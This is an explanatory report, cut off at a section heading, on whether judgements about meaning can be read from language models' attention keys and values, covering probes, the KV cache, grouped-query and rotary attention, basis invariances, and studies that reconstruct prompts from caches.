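# Reading semantic evaluations from the attention keys and values of language models

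## Keys, values and judgements about meaning: the background

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a given text. Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents text as vectors, or lists of numbers, and its attention step combines vectors from different words. For every word, that step produces a key vector, which determines how much weight later words give that word, and a value vector, which determines what they receive from it.

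Users never see a model's keys and values, but anyone who runs an open model can copy them out. This report is about what information about meaning these vectors contain, and whether someone could read a judgement from them, for instance that a review is hostile, a claim is false or an answer is good. Most published work has instead studied the residual state, the running vector from which the model computes its keys and values. A result about residual states need not hold for keys or values, so the definitions have to be exact.

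### From text to head outputs

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. The list of possible tokens is the vocabulary. Meta's 2023 open model LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has one of 151,643 (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026, *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*). Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector, called an embedding. In Llama 3 70B, an embedding has 8,192 numbers (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*).

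A token's residual state, which many papers call the hidden state, starts as the token's embedding. A stack of layers then changes it in sequence (32 layers in LLaMA 7B, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks compute an update and add it to the residual state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole account on this additive picture. The path of the residual state through the layers is called the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a "shared communication channel" between components at different depths. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual state into a score for every vocabulary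 entry, and those scores into probabilities for the next token.

An attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The 2017 transformer had 8 heads per block, with vectors of 64 numbers in each; LLaMA 7B has 32 heads with 128 numbers in each. Before the heads do anything, current models normalise the residual state, which means that they rescale it to a standard size. (The 2017 design normalised after each block instead.) Write $n_j$ for the normalised residual state of token $j$. One head then computes

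$$q_j = n_j W_Q, \qquad k_j = n_j W_K, \qquad v_j = n_j W_V,$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors. Training sets the three matrices, and after training they stay fixed. The vectors themselves are new for every token of every text.

To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including $i$. A mask excludes later tokens, so that no position can draw on text that follows it. The head divides each product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and passes the results through the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum:

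$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}.$$

These attention weights are positive and add up to 1. If the entries of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, so vectors with many entries would produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely makes progress, so they divided by $\sqrt{d}$ to bring the variance back to 1.

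Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a fourth matrix brings the sum back to the width of the residual stream:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{update to token } i = z_i W_O.$$

The vector $z_i$ is the head output. Serret compares the mechanism to a database of keys and values. An ordinary database returns the value whose key equals the query, whereas an attention head returns a blend of all the values, weighted according to how well each key matches the query.

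### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and an unrealistically small attention head, whose queries, keys and values are single numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 1. The text contains "meal", "awful" and a comma, in that order, and a later token has a query of 2. The example ignores all other tokens. A negative value represents hostile content.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
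|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meal | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| awful | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 |
| comma | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.8 | −0.20 |
| Head output | | | | | −0.29 |

"Meal" gets two thirds of the attention but contributes nothing, because its value is 0. "Awful" has the most negative value of the three, but its key matches the query poorly, so little of that value reaches the output. Most of the negative output therefore comes from the comma.

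Changing one number at a time shows what the key and the value each do. If the comma's value becomes 0, the weights don't change and the output shrinks to −0.09. If instead the comma's key drops from 0.5 to 0, its weight falls to 0.11, the weights of the other two tokens rise, and the output becomes −0.19. A token's key therefore helps determine its weight, which is multiplied by its value to give the token's contribution to the output. The query also affects the weights. With a query of −2, the same keys and values give an output of −0.86, because "awful" now gets two thirds of the weight.

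In a middle layer, a comma's value vector can carry the sentiment of the whole clause, such as hostility, because heads in earlier layers have already added information from the preceding words to the comma's residual state. Experiments on trained models have found sentiment stored at commas.

Keys and values have the same separate roles in a trained network small enough to plot. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, built a transformer with one layer, one head and vectors of two numbers. They trained it on sequences of numbers and plus signs in which the token after each plus must be the most recent even number. Over 20,000 training steps, its error at those positions fell from about 90% to nearly zero. In a plot of the network's queries and keys, the keys of even numbers lie closest to the queries of the plus signs, and the keys of odd numbers lie far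 from them. The value vectors supply the identity of the number the network outputs. Heads with 128 dimensions cannot be inspected by eye in this way, so work on large models has to rely on statistics and experiments.

### The cache, shared heads and rotation

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of every token before it. Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, illustrates the waste with the phrase "Time flies fast": a naive program recomputes the vectors for "Time" and "flies" at every step, although they never change. (The mask guarantees this, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones.) The KV cache stores them after the first computation. In Raschka's test on a small model and a 200-token text, this made generation about five times faster. Queries need no cache, since each serves only to update its own token. The price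 is memory, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. Kannekanti and colleagues give the size in bytes as

$$2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times d \times b \times T,$$

for $L$ layers, $H_{kv}$ key-value heads, $b$ bytes per number and $T$ tokens; the 2 counts keys and values. In a standard transformer, the cache is also the only route by which earlier tokens can affect later ones. Whatever the model carries forward about the tone or truth of a passage has to pass through these vectors.

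To shrink the cache, grouped-query attention has several query heads share one set of keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed the design and showed that existing models can be converted by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then continuing training for 5% of the original computation. A converted version of Google's T5 XXL with 8 groups averaged 47.1 on seven language tasks, against 47.2 for the original, and took 0.28 seconds per example instead of 1.51. Raschka writes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that by 2026 the older arrangement, with separate keys and values for each query head, had "largely given way" to this one. Three of the models that Kannekanti and colleagues measured show how much the stored vectors have shrunk.

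| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | Numbers in a residual state | Numbers in all keys of one token, per layer | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 512 KiB |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 8 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 128 KiB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 3,584 | 512 | 56 KiB |

The values take the same space as the keys. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the keys of one layer has a seventh as many numbers as a probe on the residual state, and each key serves seven query heads. DeepSeek-V3 goes further by compressing keys and values into one short vector, which it caches with a small positional part. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports that this takes 1,152 bytes per token per layer, where full heads would take 65,536. Such a model need not compute full content keys during generation (*Grouped Value Attention*,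 2026), so anyone who wants to read them has to reconstruct them first. Some hybrid models also have few attention layers to read. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists one from November 2026 with attention in only 7 of its 36 layers.

The dot product of a query and a key contains no information about word order unless the model adds some. Rotary position encoding, from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, does this by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotating every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R^i$ for the rotation at position $i$, and vectors written as columns,

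$$(R^i q_i) \cdot (R^j k_j) = q_i \cdot R^{\,j-i} k_j,$$

so the match depends on the distance between the tokens and no longer on where in the text they stand. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes this as the most common choice for models with either separate or grouped heads. The pairs rotate at very different speeds. In the usual setting the fastest turns by one radian per token, a full circle in about six tokens, while the slowest needs roughly 60,000.

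Values are not rotated, so identical content at two positions gives identical values but different rotated keys. A study of keys therefore has to state whether it took them before or after the rotation. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) examined how Google's Gemma 7B uses the different rotation speeds. A few heads use the fast pairs to attend to fixed positions, such as the preceding token. In most heads, the slow pairs have by far the largest entries, and the researchers suspect from this that these pairs carry the matching by meaning. Large entries can move the dot product a lot, but their size does not show what they encode. Some models leave part of each query and key unrotated, and according to *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025), that part contributes matching by meaning regardless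 of position.

### Another pair of "keys" and "values"

A search for work on keys and values in transformers soon turns up Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Their keys and values are something else. They observed that a feed-forward block computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x K^\top)\, V,$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function and $K$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights. The formula resembles attention, with each row of $K$ acting as a key and the matching row of $V$ as its value. In a 16-layer model with 65,536 such keys they sampled 160, collected the training passages that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key, for example, was active on text that ended in a time range.

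Feed-forward keys and values are fixed weights, so they are the same for every input and never enter the KV cache. An attention key, by contrast, belongs to one token in one text. Later work still uses the overlapping names. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024), for example, uses "value-vectors" for columns of a feed-forward weight matrix. Findings about feed-forward memories are not evidence about the per-token vectors of attention.

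### What counts as a semantic evaluation

A semantic evaluation is a judgement about what a text says or how good it is. For example, "The meal was awful" has negative sentiment, "Vienna lies on the Danube" is true, and "54" is an incorrect answer to "What is 7 × 8?" A page about bread prices in 1788 is relevant to a question about the causes of the French Revolution, but a page about modern Parisian bakeries is not. A summary that leaves out the main finding of a report is of poor quality, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

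When someone reads such a judgement from a model's vectors, it may be any of the following:

- a property of the text, which holds whatever anyone thinks of it
- the model's own assessment, meaning the verdict that the model would output if prompted for one
- the label that a human annotator or customer would attach

A review's star rating, the tone of its text and the verdict a model would give usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse. In an invented example, a customer gives some headphones five stars and writes, "Two weeks late and the box was crushed. Sound is fine." The text is mostly complaint, and a model asked for its sentiment might well answer "negative", but a dataset built from star ratings labels it "positive". A method trained on that dataset learns to predict star ratings. Only examples where the three differ can show whether it has also recovered the tone of the text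 or the model's verdict.

How far a property of a text can be separated from its human label depends on the kind of judgement. Anyone can check arithmetic with a calculator, without consulting the model or an annotator. Quality is harder to check because there is often no standard beyond what informed readers prefer, and then the property and the label are difficult to separate even in principle.

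### Probes, and the difference between decodable and used

Researchers usually read a judgement from a model's internal vectors with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a label from those vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. For sentiment, they run the model on a few thousand labelled reviews and copy a chosen vector $h$ for each. They then fit a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones, and test the fit on reviews they didn't use for fitting.

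The results depend heavily on which vector is copied. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 144,000 such tests on vision and language models, reading eight places in each layer. The best layer depended on the place within the layer, and vice versa. In most tests on language models, the normalised state just before the feed-forward block, at 60% of the depth, beat the usual choice, the final residual state. The eight places include the output of the whole attention block but not keys or values, so the study leaves open how those would compare.

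A label is decodable from a vector when a probe can predict the label from it, and the model uses that information when its output depends on it. High probe accuracy shows only that the label is decodable, and without suitable controls, that accuracy may come from an incidental feature that correlates with the label. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

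The invented head from earlier illustrates the gap. If its output matrix $W_O$ were zero, the comma would still have a value of −0.8 and a probe could still read hostility from it, but the head would add nothing to the residual stream and removing it would not change the model's prediction. The head's keys also happen to rank the three tokens in the same order as its values, so a probe with access to the keys alone would sort the tokens perfectly by hostility, even though keys only set the attention weights.

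To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read from a vector, researchers have to intervene by changing only that vector and measuring the effect on the output. In patching, the replacement vector comes from a run on a different text, such as the same review with "awful" changed to "superb". The result still needs some interpretation, because a key and a value affect the output differently. With $W_O$ restored, changing either the comma's key or its value changes the output of the invented head, but changing the key only redistributes attention among unchanged values.

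## What the attention equations imply about the content of keys and values

The equations for queries, keys and values are enough to answer some questions about these vectors. They limit what a key or a value can contain and how early in the network a judgement can appear in it. They also show that some popular measurements, such as the cosine similarity between two keys, depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The equations don't determine how much keys and values differ in practice, but several groups have measured this.

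### Nothing that the residual state lacks

Suppose someone trains a linear probe on the value $v_j = n_j W_V$ of token $j$, with direction $w$ (written as a column) and offset $b$. Substituting the definition gives

$$v_j w + b = (n_j W_V)\, w + b = n_j\, (W_V w) + b.$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the normalised residual state $n_j$, with direction $W_V w$. So for every linear probe on the value, there is a linear probe on the state that gives every token the same score. The same holds for keys, with $W_K$ in place of $W_V$. The argument also covers nonlinear probes, because any function of $v_j$ is a function of $n_j$. It covers averages over tokens too, because the average value is the average state multiplied by $W_V$. Some models add a learned constant to each key and value, but this only changes $b$.

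A layer's values can lack information that its state contains. A layer of Qwen2.5-7B maps a state of 3,584 numbers to 512 value numbers across all its heads, so at least 3,072 independent directions in the state have no effect on that layer's values. A probe on the values could not read a judgement stored along one of those directions, even though a probe on the state could. In LLaMA 7B, the value matrices of a layer's 32 heads together form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If that matrix is invertible, the heads' combined values contain all the information in the normalised state, though each head's values are only 128 numbers.

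With unlimited labelled data, a probe on values can at best match a probe on the state, but with little data it can be more accurate. A probe on one head of LLaMA 7B has 128 weights to fit instead of 4,096, and it will make fewer mistakes if the head happens to keep the relevant direction and drop distracting ones.

Values can also work better than hidden states when there are no labels and the researcher only compares vectors, as people do with pooled value embeddings. Suppose two reviews have hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number reflects the review's length and the second its sentiment. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.98, so the reviews look almost identical. If $W_V$ keeps only the second number, the values are 1 and −1 and the similarity is −1. A trained probe could ignore length without $W_V$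 by giving the first number a weight of 0.

The rule compares a value with the *normalised* state of the *same* token in the same layer. Normalisation divides each token's state by its size, so a linear probe on the raw state has no exact equivalent on the value. Odonnat and colleagues mostly got better results from a normalised state than from the raw final one, so a study that compares values with raw states could credit values with an advantage that comes from normalisation. A head output draws on many tokens, so it can easily contain information that the receiving token's own state lacks.

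Rotary position encoding adds a complication for keys. With vectors written as columns again, a fixed probe $w$ on a rotated key gives

$$w \cdot (R^j k_j) = (R^{-j} w) \cdot k_j,$$

which amounts to a probe on the unrotated key whose direction turns with the token's position. A fixed weight on one of the fastest pairs of numbers is therefore nearly useless, while for the slowest pairs the direction barely moves. Anyone who knows a token's position can undo the rotation first.

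### What the softmax cancels

Now add the same vector $c$ to every key that a head compares with a query. Each score $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ grows by the same amount, $t = q \cdot c / \sqrt{d}$, and the softmax turns that into a common factor:

$$\frac{\exp(s_j + t)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l + t)} = \frac{e^t \exp(s_j)}{e^t \sum_l \exp(s_l)} = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l)}.$$

In the invented head with the keys 1, 0 and 0.5 for "meal", "awful" and the comma, adding 3 to each key raises every product with the query by 6, from 2, 0 and 1 to 8, 6 and 7, so the weights stay at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) uses this argument to show that the constant some models add to every key is redundant. A constant added to every value shifts the head output by that same constant, because the weights add up to 1.

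Keys can therefore contain information that a probe can read but the head cannot use. Suppose every key is shifted by $c$ in hostile reviews and no key is shifted in favourable ones. A probe could then classify the reviews perfectly from any single key, but the shift would not change the head's attention weights.

In real models, the shift may not cancel exactly. Many models put the same special marker at the start of every text, and its key is always the same because later tokens can't affect it. A judgement about a review can therefore shift only the keys after the marker, which changes how the head divides its attention between the marker and the other tokens. In models with rotary encoding, the cancellation is exact only for a shift added after the rotation. A shift $c$ added before the rotation contributes $q_i \cdot R^{\,j-i} c$ to the score, which varies with the distance between the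 tokens, regardless of what the key contains. For the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions, this term hardly varies over a few hundred tokens, so the shift still nearly cancels.

Trained models have a large shared component in their keys. *SageAttention* (2024), a method for computing attention with 8-bit numbers, describes each key as "a large bias shared by all tokens" plus a small token-specific signal. The bias wastes the limited precision, so the method subtracts the average key before rounding. This leaves the attention weights mathematically unchanged, makes the rounded computation more accurate, and reduces speed by less than 0.2%.

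### Equivalent models with different similarities

The coordinates in which a head expresses its values are also arbitrary. Let $\Gamma$ be any invertible matrix of the right size. Replace $W_V$ by $W_V \Gamma$ and $W_O$ by $\Gamma^{-1} W_O$. Every value becomes $v_j \Gamma$, the head output becomes $z_i \Gamma$, and the update to the residual stream is

$$(z_i \Gamma)(\Gamma^{-1} W_O) = z_i W_O,$$

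the same as before. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that this still works when several query heads share one set of values, provided that the output matrix of each head receives the matching correction. If the model does not encode position in its queries and keys, the same trick applies to them: $k_j M$ and $q_i (M^{-1})^\top$ have the same dot product as $k_j$ and $q_i$.

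Such changes can alter how similar two vectors look. Take the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine similarity of 0, and the query (2, 3). The dot products are 5 and −1. Now multiply the first number of each key by 5 and divide the first number of the query by 5. The dot products are still 5 and −1, but the keys are (5, 1) and (5, −1), with a similarity of 0.92. (A pure rotation of the coordinates would have left the similarity alone. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses that freedom to look for coordinates in which values lose less when rounded.)

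*Your Query Is My Key* (2026) reports that Wang and Wang have worked out the complete set of these changes for standard transformers and confirmed that outputs stay the same to machine precision. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) ran a small numerical test of the same algebra on a softmax over ten output classes. It applied 100 random changes of basis, each combined with a common shift that the softmax cancels. No probability changed by more than $3.5 \times 10^{-14}$.

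Rotary encoding leaves much less freedom for keys, because a change of coordinates must now give the same result whether the model applies it before or after the rotation. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) explains that this allows only one rotation and one positive rescaling within each pair of numbers. For a head with vectors of 128 numbers, that cuts the free choices from 16,384 to 128. The stretch in the example would be impossible if the two numbers formed a pair. But different pairs can still be rescaled by different amounts, which can change cosine similarities just as drastically. Query heads that share keys must also share the rescaling, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) confirms that this narrows the choice without removing it. The rotary restriction doesn't apply to values, because they are never rotated.

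| Measurement on one head | Same in every equivalent model? |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | Yes |
| Accuracy of a linear probe, fitted afresh without a penalty on large weights | Yes |
| Length and direction of $v_j W_O$ | Yes |
| Cosine similarity between two keys or two values | No |
| Length of $k_j$ or $v_j$ | No |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) of keys or values | No |

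*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives KeyDiff as a practical case. This method saves memory by dropping tokens from the KV cache according to the cosine similarities among their keys, so two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function could lead it to drop different tokens. Cosine similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of what a head does with the vectors. It can still be informative, because training does not pick coordinates at random, and a pattern that recurs in several separately trained models probably reflects something about how they learn.

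### Projecting vectors onto the vocabulary

Early attempts to read meaning from attention vectors translated them into words. In a technique called the logit lens, researchers take the matrix $E$ that turns the final residual state into vocabulary scores, apply it to a vector from the middle of the network and list the highest-scoring words.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, applied this idea to weights, mostly those of GPT-2. For each head they formed the products $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$. Both are the same in every equivalent basis, and GPT-2 has no rotary encoding, which would complicate them. Multiplying each product on both sides by $E$ gives a table with a score for every pair of vocabulary entries. The query-key table shows which words attract attention from which others, and the value-output table shows which words a head promotes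 when it attends to a given word. They found that some of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads relate words by gender, geography, spelling or topic, though they chose by hand which heads to present.

In one experiment, they trained the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the old weights from the new, and projected the differences onto the vocabulary. The changes in $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ often mapped to words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes in $W_O$ did not. Training on sentiment had therefore moved the matrices that produce keys and values in directions related to sentiment. However, the evidence is a sample of word lists, and it describes weights. It does not show what the key or value of a particular comma contains, because in upper layers those vectors are computed from states that already include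 a good deal of context.

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) projected the vectors themselves. They ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is", and compared the top 50 words of different vectors. When they projected head outputs directly, the top words overlapped with those of the attention block's output no more than expected by chance. After multiplication by $W_O$, the overlap appeared and grew with depth, then fell somewhat in the last layers. The attention equations predict that direct projection will fail, because a value before $W_O$ is in coordinates specific to its head, and no fixed mapping can translate those into words.

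With the correction, the projections look sensible. For "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention block raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%, and its two largest head outputs corresponded to Japanese concepts and to cities. Katz and Belinkov also found that the values with the most attention shared the most words with their head's output. Some of this overlap is expected, because the output is a sum in which those values have the largest weights.

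Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They used small models and could only find meanings that correspond to single words, so their methods are better suited to finding capital cities than to finding the judgement that an argument is circular. Work on reading weights has continued with quantities designed for current architectures. For example, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* derives such quantities for models with rotary encoding and uses them to predict what a head specialises in without running the model on any text.

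### Why attention weights need value norms

Before that, many studies read attention weights alone, on the assumption that a token with a large weight matters a lot. In the invented head, "meal" has two thirds of the weight and contributes nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that something similar happens in BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. They measured a token's contribution to a head by the length, or norm, of the vector that the head actually adds:

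$$\| a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \| = a_{ij}\, \| v_j W_O \|.$$

Since they measured the length after $W_O$, the result does not depend on the head's coordinates.

In one study, BERT processed 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that its heads put a lot of attention on the separator, a special token that marks where a passage ends, although changing that attention did not affect the model's predictions. The norm of $v_j W_O$, the value vector after the output projection, explains why. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and this norm was −0.69, so heads that attended to them more tended to receive shorter vectors from them. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), whereas attention weights showed almost no relation to frequency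 (0.06).

A map of attention weights is therefore poor evidence that a model based its evaluation on a particular phrase. Norms are better evidence, but two long vectors can cancel, and a vector's length shows how much a head adds but not what. The low average norm for punctuation in BERT also does not rule out that some heads in other models get sentiment information from commas. Patching has since provided a more direct test of whether a token's contribution matters. Current models show the same pattern as BERT, often attending heavily to the first tokens of a text, and methods that shrink the cache are commonly designed to keep those tokens.

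### Keys are more alike than values

Most measurements of how keys and values differ come from engineers who want to compress the cache. In *Homogeneous Keys, Heterogeneous Values*, Cui and Xu (2025) computed the cosine similarity between each token's key and the keys of other tokens, then checked whether those similarities fall in the same order for adjacent tokens. They did the same for values. The average correlation between these orderings was above 0.7 for keys and below 0.4 for values, in models including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. These are not correlations between the vectors themselves. Cui and Xu also report an average correlation of 0.727 between the attention that adjacent tokens receive.

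The shared offset may account for part of this. Suppose every key is $c + e_j$, where $c$ is three times as long as the token-specific part $e_j$, and these parts are all at right angles to each other and to $c$. The cosine similarity between any two keys is then 9/10, although their token-specific parts have nothing in common. A dominant offset can also make the rankings agree. If every key is roughly $c$, then every key's similarity to the key of token $j$ is roughly the similarity of $c$ to the key of token $j$, so all tokens rank the others in nearly the same order, whether or not they are neighbours. Cui and Xu compared keys with the offset still in them. Subtracting the average key first would show how much similarity is left.

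The softmax cancels any offset shared by all the attention scores, so such an offset cannot explain the 0.727. Position might explain some of that figure, since two neighbouring tokens are at almost the same distance from any later query.

The contrast is larger for images. *KVCapsule* (Huang, Srikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) examined image tokens in vision-language models, using 500 examples. The table gives the average cosine similarity between tokens and the number of dimensions (out of 128) needed to capture 95% of the variation.

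| Layer | Similarity of keys | Similarity of values | Dimensions for keys | Dimensions for values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 1 | 114 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 37 | 113 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 57 | 113 |

A large offset would produce a similarity of 0.99, and the fall with depth would be consistent with a token-specific part that grows from layer to layer. Values seem to have only a weak offset. *VC-Attention* (2026) found that, in video-generating models, subtracting the average from each block of 128 neighbouring values removed only about 17% of their squared length. These picture and video results may not carry over to text, but they suggest the same conclusion as those of Cui and Xu.

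Comparisons between heads avoid the problem of the offset. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether one head's vector for a token can be predicted from other heads' vectors for the same token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear combination of five other heads accounted for 76% of the variance in a head's keys on ordinary web text. This figure measures variation around the average, so a constant offset does not contribute to it. Heads in an untrained network had almost no such relationship, so training creates it.

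The researchers then ran the model with half of its key heads, half of its value heads, or both replaced by predictions. The intact model averaged 36.77% accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell by 1.97 points with predicted keys, 4.30 with predicted values and 6.73 with both. The paper's summary table labels these averages as results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but accuracy on GSM8K alone fell from 75.35% to 74.60% with predicted keys and to 72.78% with predicted values. When the researchers fitted the predictions on psychology questions instead of mathematics, the model kept 92% of its original mathematics score with predicted keys and 86% with predicted values.

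A likely reason lies in the weight matrices. During the training of another model, OLMo 2, the key matrices of the heads in a layer came to read more and more of the same directions in the residual state, while the value matrices stayed nearly orthogonal, meaning they read different directions. Which directions a matrix reads does not depend on the head's internal coordinates, so this evidence is more reliable than any cosine similarity. Because the value matrices overlap less, the values of all heads in a layer should together cover more of the residual state than the keys do, which matters for probing.

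None of this establishes that values hold more *meaning* than keys. Errors in keys and values do different kinds of damage, and which errors seem worse depends on how the damage is measured. When Huang and colleagues compared attention patterns instead of task accuracy, approximating keys did more harm than approximating values, as expected, since keys directly affect the pattern. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) proposes that keys encode a token's role and values its content, but offers no measurements. A judgement about a whole text might also well be a small component shared by many tokens, which a statistic based on differences between neighbouring tokens would miss.

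### The earliest layer and token for a judgement

The order of computation limits where anyone should look for a judgement. Write $x_j^{(m)}$ for the residual state of token $j$ after layer $m$, with $x_j^{(0)}$ as its embedding. The next layer computes

$$k_j^{(m+1)} = \mathrm{norm}\big(x_j^{(m)}\big)\, W_K^{(m+1)}, \qquad v_j^{(m+1)} = \mathrm{norm}\big(x_j^{(m)}\big)\, W_V^{(m+1)}.$$

A layer computes its keys and values before its attention and feed-forward blocks have added anything. Any information that layer $m$ adds about a token therefore reaches that token's keys and values in layer $m+1$ at the earliest.

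In a model with rotary encoding, a token's first-layer value and unrotated key depend only on the token itself. For example, the comma after "awful" and the comma after "superb" have identical first-layer values. The comma's value can carry information about "awful" only from layer 2 onwards. The last layer's updates affect the prediction but not any of the token's keys or values. If the model computes an evaluation only in that layer, the token's cached vectors will not contain it. The evaluation can enter the cache later if the model generates it as a token and then processes that token.

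The causal mask also prevents a token's keys and values from reflecting later text. In "The meal was awful, everyone had warned me, but I loved it," the keys and values of the first clause are the same in every layer as they would be if the text stopped there. A judgement that takes account of the ending can appear only in the vectors of the last few words, and averaging over all tokens dilutes it with vectors that don't reflect the ending.

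An instruction cannot change the keys and values of text that comes before it. If a prompt gives a review and then asks whether it is fair, the review's keys and values can contain whatever the model computes about any review, but nothing that depends on how the question defines fairness. Putting the question first removes this restriction. A study that reads a model's verdict from the vectors of the judged text has to report which order it used.

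### Text recovered from caches

The cache holds far more than a vague impression of a text, which makes it a more promising place to look for judgements. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with access to a cache and the model's weights can often reconstruct what the user typed. The tests used 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations.

The most direct approach is to solve the equation $v_j = n_j W_V$, or its counterpart for keys, for the unknown state. On LLaMA 7B, this recovered the prompts almost perfectly from the first layer, with a similarity to the original text of 1.00 on a scale where unrelated text scores near 0. The score was 0.07 from a middle layer and 0.09 from the last. The algebra is equally valid in all three layers, but it returns the state that entered the layer. In the first layer, that state is the embedding of a single token,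 which identifies the token. In later layers, the state blends the token with its context, so there is no list of known states to match it against.

Direct inversion also needs a square, invertible matrix. Where query heads share keys and values, the matrix maps a long state to a shorter vector, so many states give the same result. The approach failed even in the first layer of two larger Llama models of this type. It still succeeded in the first layer of the small Llama 3.2 1B, which Luo and colleagues attribute to matrices that are large relative to the model's residual state.

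The strongest method that does not use inversion recovered prompts nearly word for word from the first, middle or last layer of five models. It needed the exact weights and failed with those of a different model. So the deeper layers do retain the wording, but in a form that is harder to extract. Luo and colleagues propose a defence that uses the freedom to change coordinates. It disguises the cached vectors with secret invertible matrices and reorders them in a way that attention can compensate for.

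If a review can be reconstructed from its cached keys and values, a sufficiently powerful decoder may predict its sentiment, relevance or quality by working out the evaluation itself, rather than by reading out one the model has made. A linear probe can also do this to a limited extent. In the first layer, the average value over a review is an average of fixed vectors, one for each word, so a linear probe on it adds up a fixed score per word. Negative scores for words like "awful" and positive scores for words like "superb" are enough to classify many reviews correctly. A probe on a later layer therefore gives evidence that the model has formed a judgement only if it does better than these word scores.

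## Keys and values pooled into representations of a text's meaning

A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, constructed so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search tools compare the embedding of a query with those of many documents and return the closest. Models trained for this purpose produce the most accurate embeddings, but an ordinary language model can also provide one if its internal vectors are pooled, for example by averaging the residual states of all tokens. In 2026, several groups pooled keys and values instead and tested the resulting embeddings on tasks from the standard Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB).

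### From truth conditions to values

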